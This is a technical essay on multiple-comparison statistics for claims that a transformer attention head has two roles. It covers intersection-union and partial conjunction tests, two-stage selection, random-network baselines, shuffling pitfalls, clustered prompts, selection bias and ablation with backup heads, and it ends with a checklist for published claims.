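The test for two named roles is an intersection-union test. Berger (1980) developed it for quality control in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. An upholstery fabric had to meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and fire resistance, and a buyer wanted at most a 5% risk of accepting a fabric that failed any of them. Berger proposed testing each standard at the 5% level and accepting the fabric only if it passed every test.

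The individual tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the fabric is unacceptable, it fails at least one standard, and the buyer can accept it only if the test of that standard gives a false positive. This happens at most 5% of the time, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. Berger suspected that such a simple test was not new, but could not find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control.

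A head must pass a separate test for each role before it is said to have both. If each test is run at the 5% level, the risk of a false claim is highest when the head clearly has one role and falls just short of the threshold for the other. It then passes both tests about 5% of the time. A head exactly at the threshold for both roles would pass both tests only 0.25% of the time if the tests were independent.

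Suppose a researcher picked head B and roles 1 and 2 before seeing any results. The larger of the two p-values is 0.04, so the claim that head B has both roles passes at the 5% level. If the researcher named the roles in advance but searched all three heads for them, the p-values would be 0.0046, 0.04 and 0.30. Both Holm and BH would then accept the claim for head A only.

A researcher who searches every head for any pair of roles has many more chances to find one. Nine roles form 36 pairs, so BERT's 144 heads give $36 \times 144 = 5{,}184$ claims to test. The Bonferroni correction would require the larger p-value in a pair to be at most 0.05/5,184, or about 0.00001.

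Controlling the family-wise error rate doesn't require counting pairs, though. A false claim about a pair includes at least one false label, so a procedure that keeps the probability of any false label in the table below 5% also keeps the probability of any false pair below 5%. Holm over the 1,296 individual tests starts from a cut-off of 0.05/1,296, or about 0.00004, which is four times as lenient as a cut-off based on the number of pairs. In the 12-value example, Holm over the individual tests gives head A roles 1 and 2. Bonferroni over the 18 possible pairs would not support that claim, because 0.0046 is above 0.05/18, or 0.0028.

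This shortcut doesn't work for the false discovery rate. A table can have few false labels overall while most of its second labels are false, so a researcher who wants to limit the share of false pairs must apply BH to the pairs themselves. In the example, applying BH to the 18 pairs accepts none of them.

### At least two roles, whichever they are

Often the claim is only that a head has several roles. In 2008, Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller introduced the partial conjunction test for claims of this form. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than $u$ of $n$ effects are real. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, describe the method as ignoring the $u-1$ smallest p-values and combining the rest into a test for at least one real effect. With Bonferroni as the combining rule, the p-value is

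$$p^{u/n} = (n-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

or 1 if this is larger, where $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$-th smallest p-value.

The intersection-union test explains why this works. If a head has at most one of four roles, there is at least one set of three roles that it lacks entirely. To show that the head has two or more roles, a researcher must therefore reject, for every set of three, the hypothesis that the head has none of them. Bonferroni gives each set a p-value of three times the smallest in that set, and the overall p-value is the largest of these results. It comes from the set that leaves out the head's smallest p-value, so it equals three times the second-smallest of the four. When $u = n$, the formula reduces to the largest p-value, as in Berger's test.

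The p-values for having two or more roles are 0.0138 for head A, 0.12 for head B and 0.90 for head C. When BH is applied across the three heads, A passes because its p-value is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, while B and C exceed their thresholds. Counting significant results gave both A and B several roles. B's second-smallest p-value, 0.04, is weak evidence of a second role because it is the smallest from three tests. If B had only role 1, at least one of those three tests would give a p-value of 0.04 or lower about 11.5% of the time, assuming they were independent.

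The partial conjunction test makes a large difference when there are more roles. If all 144 heads had exactly one of nine roles, uncorrected testing at the 5% level would give about 48 of them a false second role, while the partial conjunction test would give about seven of them one. If BH were also applied across the heads, the probability of wrongly accepting even one would be at most 5%, provided BH's conditions hold.

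Very strong evidence for one effect says little about how many there are. Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli (2009), in *Selective inference in complex research*, applied the test to genes linked to type 2 diabetes in four groups of patients. For the gene FTO, the p-values in the four groups were 0.00000002, 0.00000054, 0.017 and 0.25:

| Claim about FTO | p-value |
|---|---|
| Linked to diabetes in at least one group | 0.00000000000044 |
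| In at least two | 0.0000005 |
| In at least three | 0.0275 |
| In all four | 0.25 |

Benjamini and colleagues combined the p-values with Fisher's method instead of Bonferroni. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so several moderately small ones can together give a smaller one. For head A, it would give a p-value of 0.002 for two or more roles, compared with 0.0138 under Bonferroni. But it assumes the tests are independent, which is reasonable for separate groups of patients but not for roles scored on the same attention weights.

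Wang and Owen point out that the test can also give a lower limit on the number of roles. For head A, the p-value for at least three roles is $2 \times 0.011 = 0.022$, and for all four it is 0.60. If the researcher chose A in advance, they can be 95% confident that it has at least three roles. Testing each number in turn needs no extra correction. If the head has two roles, for example, the researcher can overstate the number only by wrongly accepting "at least three", which happens at most 5% of the time. If the researcher instead searched all three heads, 0.022 would be above BH's cut-off of 0.0167, and the evidence would support only "at least two".

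*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses partial conjunction tests to check whether one algorithm outperforms another on at least $u$ of $N$ datasets. Researchers could use the same tests to check whether a head has a given role on at least $u$ of $N$ tasks. Pande and colleagues' labels varied between their four tasks, and testing whether a head has a role on at least three of them would identify the more stable labels.

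Partial conjunction tests can have little power when most null hypotheses are true by a wide margin. In *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses*, Dickhaus, Heller and colleagues call the standard approach potentially "extremely conservative" and suggest discarding many of the large p-values before correcting the rest. In the four-role test, a head with no role passes at the 5% level only about 0.16% of the time. A head with one obvious role passes 4.9% of the time, so the test is barely conservative for such heads. Pande and colleagues found that only 9% of heads in BERT had no role, so the loss of power may be smaller there than in genetics, where most variants affect none of the traits.

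### Choosing heads first, then roles

When a researcher picks heads because their results look promising and then tests the roles in each, the selection makes false role labels more common among those heads.

*Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) calculates how large this effect can be. With 100 heads, two tests per head and no real roles, a researcher might pick every head with a p-value below 0.05, then apply Bonferroni within each picked head. On average, 9.75% of all heads are picked and 4.9% get a false label. About half of the picked heads therefore have a false label, although the error rate within each head was supposed to be 5%.

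Their remedy is to reduce the error rate within each chosen head in proportion to the share of heads chosen. If a researcher chooses $R$ of $m$ heads and the target is $q$, each chosen head is tested at level $Rq/m$. Each of the $m$ heads then contributes at most

$$\frac{1}{R} \times \frac{Rq}{m} = \frac{q}{m}$$

to the average error over the chosen heads, so the total is at most $q$.

The method doesn't specify how to choose the heads. One option is a combined p-value based on Simes's method, which sorts a head's $n$ p-values, multiplies the $t$-th smallest by $n/t$ and takes the minimum. In the example, the procedure works as follows:

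1. The Simes p-values for heads A, B and C are 0.0004, 0.008 and 0.12.
2. BH over the three heads chooses A and B.
3. Two of three heads were chosen, so the level within each is $0.05 \times 2/3$, or 0.033.
4. BH at that level gives A three roles, because its third p-value, 0.011, is below $0.033 \times 3/4 = 0.025$. It gives B one role, because 0.04 is above $0.033 \times 2/4 = 0.017$.

This two-stage procedure controls two error rates. The first stage limits the expected share of chosen heads that have no role. The second limits the share of false labels per head, averaged over the chosen heads. If a head has three labels and one is false, its share is one third. The second guarantee doesn't limit the share for any particular head, and it requires either independence between heads or positive dependence throughout the table. Heads tested on the same texts are not independent, and some roles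 compete for attention, so the guarantee is approximate at best.

Neither guarantee limits false claims that a head has several roles. If each of the 144 heads had exactly one of the nine roles, and that role was easy to detect, the first stage would select every head, and BH would run within each head at the full 5% level. It would then accept a second role with a p-value below $2 \times 0.05/9$, or about 0.011. With independent tests, about 12 heads would get a false second role, although the share of false labels, averaged across heads, would be only about 4%.

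Choosing the heads with the partial conjunction test solves this. In the example, only A is chosen, which reduces the level within it to 0.05/3, or 0.0167. A still gets three roles, because 0.011 is below $0.0167 \times 3/4 = 0.0125$. The first stage now limits the share of chosen heads that don't have several roles, and the second stage names the roles. Any head that passes the first stage gets at least two roles in the second, because at least two of its p-values are small enough. But the second stage can name more roles than the first supports. The evidence for "at least three roles" in A was too weak after searching three heads, so one of its three labels is less secure than the claim that it has at least two.

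### The precedent in genetics

Geneticists have worked for years on the same problem. They call a genetic variant's influence on several traits pleiotropy, and their tables have a row for each variant and a column for each trait. *A 2-step strategy for detecting pleiotropic effects on multiple longitudinal traits* explains that the conventional approach was to test each trait separately and look for variants with more than one significant result, which inflates the family-wise error rate.

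*A powerful method for pleiotropic analysis under composite null hypothesis* instead tests the null hypothesis that a variant affects at most one of two traits. A 2026 study, *Familial and genetic overlap between Sjögren's disease and other autoimmune diseases*, used a version of that test adjusted for people who served as controls for both diseases. Shared controls make the results for the two diseases dependent, and testing two roles on the same texts has a similar effect. The intersection-union test needs no such adjustment because it is valid under any dependence.

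In *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries*, Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015) applied two-stage selection to whole tables, using Simes p-values to choose variants. They first simulated 3,000 variants and 100 traits. Sixty variants each affected 25 traits, and the rest affected none. Applying BH to all 300,000 tests together controlled the false discovery rate for individual labels, but not for variants. The few false labels were scattered across the 2,940 variants with no effect, and each one could make its variant a false discovery. Applying BH to each variant separately also failed, because it ignored the number of variants. Two-stage selection controlled both the share of false variants and the average share of false traits per chosen variant.

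They then analysed 216,130 variants and 23 flowering traits in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*:

| Method | Variants found | Variant–trait links found |
|---|---|---|
| BH over the whole table | 139 | 161 |
| Two-stage selection | 131 | 174 |

The eight variants that only the first method found were each linked to a single trait. Two-stage selection found fewer variants but linked some of them to more traits, including two extra traits for a variant in a gene with a known role in flowering. Nobody knows which links are real, so finding more links doesn't show that a method was more accurate.

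In a simulation with 100,000 variants, Peterson and colleagues found that two-stage selection had more power overall but was worse at detecting variants linked to only one trait. A researcher who used it on attention heads should expect it to miss some heads with one role and find more labels for heads with several. The share of multi-role heads among those it found would therefore be a biased estimate of their share in the model.

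Geneticists usually have good reason to believe that every trait has some genetic basis, so Peterson and colleagues treated finding a variant as the important discovery and grouped the tests by variant. Grouping tests by head makes sense for the same reason when the question is what each head does.

### Roles that share targets

All these tests use roles as researchers have defined them, so attention to a token that is in two sieves, such as "dogs" in "dogs bark", still counts toward both roles. With 1,000 inputs like this, both roles' p-values, including the larger one, would be close to zero.

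To separate the roles, a researcher can restrict the test to inputs where the sieves are disjoint, meaning that they have no tokens in common. In "the dogs in the yard bark", the subject is four places before the verb, outside the local sieve of two places on either side. Consider three heads and an input of 40 tokens:

- The first follows distance. It gives 62.5% of its attention to the five local tokens, divided equally, and spreads the rest evenly.
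- The second follows grammar. It gives 40% to the subject and spreads the rest evenly.
- The third does both. It gives 40% to the subject, divides another 40% equally between the five local tokens, and gives the rest to other tokens.

Their sieve bias scores from the verb are:

| Head | Nearby subject: local score | Nearby subject: subject score | Distant subject: local score | Distant subject: subject score |
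|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows distance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Follows grammar | 3.7 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 16.0 |
| Does both | 6.4 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 16.0 |

All three heads exceed the threshold of 3 for both roles when the subjects are nearby, but only the third head exceeds it for both when the subjects are distant. The researcher can calculate both p-values on the distant subjects and apply the intersection-union test.

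The distance to the subject should vary from sentence to sentence, or a head that always attends four places back could be mistaken for a subject head. A useful control is to take the subject's distance from another sentence and compare each head's attention to the token at that distance with its attention to the real subject. A head that follows grammar should attend more to the real subject.

This test could miss a head that switches between roles. Such a head might give 90% of its attention to the subject from a verb, and attend to neighbouring words from every other word. From the verb, it would have at most 10% left for the local tokens, so its local score there would be at most 0.8. The researcher should therefore also test the local role from words that have no subject, where the subject role can't take attention away from it.

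Separating the sieves reduces the number of usable inputs. If only 200 of 1,000 texts contain a suitable verb, a head needs an average score about 0.24 standard deviations above the threshold to pass a test corrected for 144 heads, compared with 0.11 if all 1,000 are usable. Collecting more text solves this for subjects and verbs, but some roles overlap in almost every input. The previous token is nearly always in the same sentence as the current one, so the previous-token sieve hardly ever lies outside the block sieve. A researcher can then test whether a head attends to the rest of the sentence, and whether it prefers the previous token to the rest, but can't test the previous-token role on its own.

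This is harder with a longer list of roles, because different pairs may need different inputs. The partial conjunction test needs one p-value per role, so each role's targets would have to lie outside all the other roles' sieves. If too few inputs meet that condition, the researcher can test each pair on its own inputs, take the larger p-value in each pair, and multiply the smallest of these by the number of pairs. Nine roles make 36 pairs, so the multiplier is 36, whereas the partial conjunction test multiplies the second-smallest p-value by eight.

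Even when the sieves are disjoint, a head with diffuse attention can pass several tests, and its number of roles can depend on how the list defines them. For example, the previous-token and next-token sieves are disjoint, but a head that always divides its attention between the words on either side would pass both. If the list had a single local role instead, the same head would have one role.

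## Which errors remain after the correction?

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the cut-off stricter, but it doesn't fix invalid p-values. If the p-values are based on an unrealistic null hypothesis, or on prompts that are nearly copies of one another, many false labels can pass even a strict cut-off. A valid p-value also doesn't show how large an effect is or whether the model depends on the head.

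### Running the analysis on a random network

Researchers can check a method by applying it to a system that cannot contain what they are looking for, as Bennett and colleagues did with their dead salmon. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this with a copy of BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the token vectors in each layer, and extracted the principal components. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05).

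The team deliberately applied no correction and expected Bonferroni or BH to remove these correlations. But a probe they trained to predict sentiment from each layer also did better than chance. No correction removes that result, because the accuracy is real. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier can still detect words such as "terrible".

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix the mistake of comparing a probe with guessing. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on an ordinary BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. On one task, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still hold that information, but much of it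 is already in the embeddings and remains after processing with random weights.

They also tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When they kept the embeddings and randomised the layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. Part of that advantage comes from information that random layers lose, so it is weak evidence that the trained layers add information about location.

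To turn such a comparison into a test, a researcher computes the same score $T$ on the real network and on $B$ random ones:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

With $B$ random networks, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. Both are low enough to test one claim at the 0.05 level. To test a whole table of heads and roles, a researcher can record the largest score in each random network's table, as in the Westfall–Young method.

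Random weights are one of several computational nulls, which are comparison systems that lack the mechanism in question. Each helps to rule out a different explanation:

| Comparison system | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input produce the result |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The embeddings already contain the information |
| One block random | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
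| Vectors at one layer randomly rotated | The result doesn't depend on particular directions |
| Partly trained model | The result appears before the model has the ability |
| Shuffled labels | The method finds a pattern for any set of labels |

Random weights can also expose a badly designed attention score. Suppose a researcher applies the sieve bias score to a GPT-style model and divides by the average over all 40 tokens of the input, including later ones that the head cannot see. With random weights, a head attends almost equally to every visible token, so the previous token receives about $1/i$ of the attention from position $i$. Its average score is

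$$\frac{1}{39}\sum_{i=2}^{40}\frac{40}{i} \approx 3.36$$

Every head in the random network would pass the threshold of 3 and be classified as a previous-token head. The score would be almost the same for every 40-token input, so the p-values would be close to zero and would remain significant after any correction. BERT avoids this particular problem because its heads can attend to the whole input.

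Some architectures are biased towards recent tokens before any training. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) found a recency bias at initialisation in the internal vectors of models in which some layers can attend only to a local window, even when the input was random tokens. Anyone who compares a trained head with one that spreads its attention evenly across tokens would therefore attribute part of the architecture's effect to training.

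Showing that a head has two roles requires a baseline that has one role but not the other. Scoring higher than a random network isn't enough, because a random network has no roles. The baseline could be an earlier checkpoint at which the head already attended to the previous token but did not yet do induction, or an artificial head with the same average attention at each distance.

### What a better p-value cannot settle

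Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- Estimation error is variation between samples, random seeds or settings, and includes false positives from uncorrected tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when none of the roles on a list describes a head.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well.
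- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, researchers show that a probe can read a concept and conclude that the network uses it.

Multiple-comparison corrections address only part of the estimation error. Computational nulls help with mismatched claims, but the team considers non-identifiability the deeper problem. They propose treating an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a stated set of questions about the network. Its average error is

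$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives to question $q$, and $D$ measures the difference from the network's true answer. The task is identifiable if only one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error.

Their example is a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that keeps only $A$ predicts the output correctly for either input, and so does one that keeps only $B$. But if a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1 and the explanation without $A$ predicts 0. The same intervention on $B$ rules out the explanation without $B$, leaving only the one that includes both nodes.

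The team also responds to five other views. Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem, but the team replies that many proposed fixes, such as random baselines, are statistical methods applied case by case. Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, but they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Preferring simple explanations doesn't always help, because in the example $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally simple. Treating explanations as descriptive statistics works for questions about observed behaviour, but "this head performs this step" is a claim about interventions. Engineers who care only whether an explanation is useful also need a baseline, because a useless explanation can look good by chance.

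Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their requirements. A table used to choose heads for later experiments therefore doesn't need all these safeguards, but a published claim based on the table does.

### Shuffling positions that are not interchangeable

Researchers often build a null hypothesis by shuffling. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used this method to choose layers for steering. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The researchers began prompts with an instruction, such as to play someone afraid of marriage, and measured how much each head attended to it from a token near the end. They then shuffled the head's attention weights over the earlier positions 500 times, leaving out the first token and the attending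 token. A head passed if no more than about 1% of the shuffles gave the instruction at least as much attention.

They calculated the p-value without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator, but this has little effect here, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to about 1.2% at most. It matters more that the shuffle assumes the positions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the weights would be equally likely if the head did not attend preferentially to the instruction. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows that permutation tests are generally invalid without this property, except under strict conditions.

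Attention weights tend to favour recent tokens, which can bias a test for a head's role even after the correction. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that average attention in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama-3-8B peaked at the current token and its near neighbours. *Less Is More* (2025) found that all heads gave high attention to the most recent tokens during step-by-step reasoning. In the steering study, the instruction was far from the end of the prompt, so a preference for recent tokens would make the test miss heads. The same preference would help heads pass a test of the local role.

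Neighbouring positions also tend to receive similar attention, and shuffling removes this pattern. Suppose a prompt has 30 eligible tokens in six phrases of five. A head divides nearly all its attention equally among the tokens of one phrase, and the choice of phrase has nothing to do with the instruction. If the instruction is one of the phrases, the head attends to it one time in six. A random shuffle puts all five large weights on the instruction only once in 142,506 tries, so the head's result is significant almost every time this happens. The false-positive rate is about 17% instead of 1%.

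Shuffling whole phrases gives the correct p-value of 1/6. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes a similar remedy for time series, sliding one past the other so that each keeps its internal pattern. Brain researchers rotate whole maps for the same reason, as in *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories*.

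One prompt with six phrases cannot give a p-value below 1/6, so the researcher has to combine prompts. If the instruction was a head's top phrase in 20 of 50 independent prompts, compared with about eight expected by chance, the p-value would be below 0.0001.

Keeping phrases together doesn't remove the preference for recent tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the attention on a token by the head's average attention at about the same distance, excluding tokens that heads attend to by default. Suppose a head's attention is proportional to one over the distance. Among 39 earlier tokens, the previous one gets about nine times the average attention, but after this division its score is 1, which means no preference.

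This baseline suits roles that depend on content, such as attending to a verb's subject. It is useless for the previous-token role, which is defined by distance, because every head would score 1.

### When a thousand prompts are worth 64

Researchers often generate prompts from a few templates by changing the names or objects. A head's scores on prompts from one template tend to be alike, so each new prompt adds less information than an independent one would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the standard formulas for correlated measurements. For $n$ prompts with $k$ from each template,

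$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. With 20 templates, 50 prompts from each and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 15.7, and 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 64 independent ones:

| 1,000 prompts made from | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 1$ |
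|---|---|---|---|
| 5 templates | 91 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 templates | 290 | 64 | 20 |
| 200 templates | 833 | 455 | 200 |

Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches the number of templates divided by $\rho$. For 20 templates and $\rho = 0.3$, this limit is about 67.

A test that ignores the design effect inflates its $z$-statistics by a factor of about 4, the square root of the design effect. Even a Bonferroni correction over 2,304 tests then gives little protection. A head exactly at the sieve threshold should pass about 0.002% of the time but would pass about 15%.

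For attention scores, $\rho$ will vary by head and role, and researchers can estimate it from their own data. Published results suggest that templates matter. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small used different circuits for different templates of a grammar task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from one version of a task could perform poorly on another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reported that a change of template can alter how a head works even when the head remains in use.

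The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each template and treat the averages as the data. Clustered standard errors serve a similar purpose but keep the individual scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that they count a group of perfectly correlated scores as one observation and leave uncorrelated scores unaffected. But they are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and says that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test has a real error rate of 8% to 12%.

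For the Westfall–Young method, the researcher should toss one coin per template instead of one per prompt. Twenty templates give over a million possible outcomes, but five give only 32, so with five no p-value can be below 0.03.

When two heads are compared on the same prompts, some of the variation cancels out because both are tested on the same templates. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, accounted for this in its comparisons. Ignoring the clustering would have overstated the precision of its comparisons between groups of prompts more than fivefold. But comparing models on the same prompts improved precision, so the usual adjustment would have gone in the wrong direction.

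### Choosing a head and measuring it on the same prompts

Suppose a researcher removes each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, and none of them affects the task. The measured effects still vary because of sampling error, and the largest will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. If the researcher reports that head's effect from the same prompts, the reported effect will be too large.

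Correcting for 144 tests raises the threshold for deciding that a head's effect is real, but it doesn't correct the estimate of the effect's size. It makes the exaggeration worse, because only large overestimates pass the higher threshold. If a head's true effect is 2 standard errors, its measured effect averages 2.6 standard errors when it passes an uncorrected 5% test. When it passes Bonferroni for 144 heads, the average is 3.8, nearly twice the true effect. This exaggeration can also distort comparisons between roles. If a researcher picks a head for its effect on one task and then tests it on a second, only the first effect is inflated, so the second role will look less important next to the first than it is.

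The remedy is to choose the head and its roles on one set of prompts and measure them on another. The two sets should use different templates, because otherwise the second may share the peculiarities of the first. Huang's word-copying experiment used separate halves this way.

Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for the final test, but it also reduces the number of comparisons to correct for. If five claims are selected using the first 500 inputs, the tests on the second 500 need a correction for only five comparisons. A head then needs a mean score 0.10 standard deviations above the threshold, compared with 0.13 for a test on all 1,000 inputs corrected for 2,304 comparisons. The head also has to stand out in the first half, so weak roles may never be tested in the second.

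Confirmation matters because small changes in the data can change the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated circuit discovery on random resamples of the same prompts. The circuits differed from one another and reproduced the model's behaviour less faithfully than circuits found with paraphrased prompts.

A result that holds on new data from the same source can still fail in a different kind of experiment. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. It tested how well the model's attention predicts which genes change when scientists suppress one gene. Kendiukhov chose the best of 18 layers on part of the data, measured it on the rest, and repeated this five times with different splits.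 Layer 15 was best every time, and its attention predicted the changes slightly better than simple correlations between genes did ($p = 0.017$ after Bonferroni correction). But in experiments that activated genes instead, attention did worse than correlation.

### Does the model need the head?

A head's attention can match a role very reliably without the model relying on the head for that role. To test for this in Geneformer, Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known links between regulatory genes and their targets, then removed the top heads. If the model's predictions depended on these heads, removing them should have made the predictions worse. Kendiukhov measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed gets a higher score than one that didn't. The AUROC was 0.704 before any heads were removed.

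| Heads removed | Fall in AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | −0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| 10 random | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random | 0.0071 | Below 0.00000001 |
| 50 random | 0.0002 | 0.35 |

The study applied the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction to 95 p-values, and the result for removing 20 random heads is far too strong to be caused by multiple testing. Kendiukhov concluded that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But the results varied between random sets. Removing 50 random heads did no significant harm, and neither did two of the three random sets in an earlier run, so the effect seems to depend on which heads were drawn.

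A more basic problem may be that Kendiukhov read the outcome from attention in layer 13 after each removal, since the starting value of 0.704 is also that layer's score. If so, nothing later in the network could have changed the outcome. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 had no effect, while removing the MLP in layer 8 did harm. Attention matched known gene links best in the late layers, so many of the top heads are probably there, whereas random heads come from all layers.

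Removing the top heads also changed the model's own output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can do without the top heads. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the experiment had no decisive positive control, such as a set of heads already known to matter for the outcome.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives a clearer example in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in the transformer's first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when the researchers removed it.

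To show that a model needs a head for a role, researchers should measure something downstream of the head. They should compare the effect of removing the head with the effects of removing many random heads from the same layer, and decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. They also need to check that the experiment can detect a head known to be important.

### Roles hidden by other heads

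An ablation can also miss a role that a head has. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that researchers can remove 70% to 90% of heads without catastrophic failure. Some of those heads may be unimportant, but others may have roles that the remaining heads take over after the ablation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined three heads that help GPT-2 small complete a sentence with the right name. Normally the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A researcher who removed only the three main heads could conclude that they hardly matter. If one of them also had a second role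 with no backups, that would seem to be its only role.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured each remaining head's effect on the output twice, before and after removing the main heads:

$$\text{growth} = \text{effect with the main heads removed} - \text{effect with them present}$$

They ranked the 141 remaining heads by this growth. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal did the most similar damage. When these sets were removed on new prompts, a known backup ranked above another head only 40% of the time, where chance is 50%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

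It is less clear what a backup head does when the main heads are present. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that become active when others fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups are always active and normally oppose the main signal. On their account, the opposition disappears when the main signal does, and this looks like repair.

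They varied the signal in small steps. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the main component behaves normally, at 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at −1 it carries the opposite answer. They modelled another component's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the component supports the answer more as the signal weakens. If a backup component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise, rather than change linearly.

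Ahmad and colleagues picked 81 components from the weights of four language models before running any intervention. With the false discovery rate held at 5%, 68 of them had slopes that differed significantly from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well, although the team notes that other smooth curves might fit too. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern, all opposing the signal.

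If this is right, suppressing a name in the intact model and supporting it after an ablation are the same behaviour at two intervention strengths, so listing them as separate roles would count it twice. Zeroing a component and replacing it with its average would also be interventions of different strengths, and researchers shouldn't compare their effects as if they came from the same experiment. Varying the strength gradually avoids this problem and can show whether a head responds steadily or switches on.

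### A checklist for published claims

These questions apply to any claim that a particular head has two roles:

| Question | What a convincing study does |
|---|---|
| Do the roles have different targets? | Tests them on inputs where one behaviour cannot satisfy both definitions |
| Does the test match the claim? | Uses the larger p-value for two named roles, or a partial conjunction test for any two |
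| How much did the researchers try? | Corrects for every head, role, task and cut-off that could have led to the claim |
| Would a system without the second role pass? | Runs the same analysis on a comparison system that has only the first |
| Is the shuffle realistic? | Preserves the head's preference for certain distances and the similarity of neighbouring tokens |
| How many independent inputs are there? | Reports the number of templates or source texts and allows for clustering |
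| Is the effect inflated by selection? | Measures it on new templates after fixing the head and roles |
| Does the model need the head for both roles? | Shows harm to both tasks, beyond that of removing random heads from the same layer, and little harm to a third task |
| Are the roles separate inside the head? | Removes one behaviour and shows that the other survives |
| Could other heads hide an effect? | Repeats the ablation with likely backups removed, or varies its strength |

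Kissane and colleagues' evidence that head 10.2 in GPT-2 small has two roles does not yet meet these standards. It still lacks a third task and an intervention that removes only one of the two behaviours.
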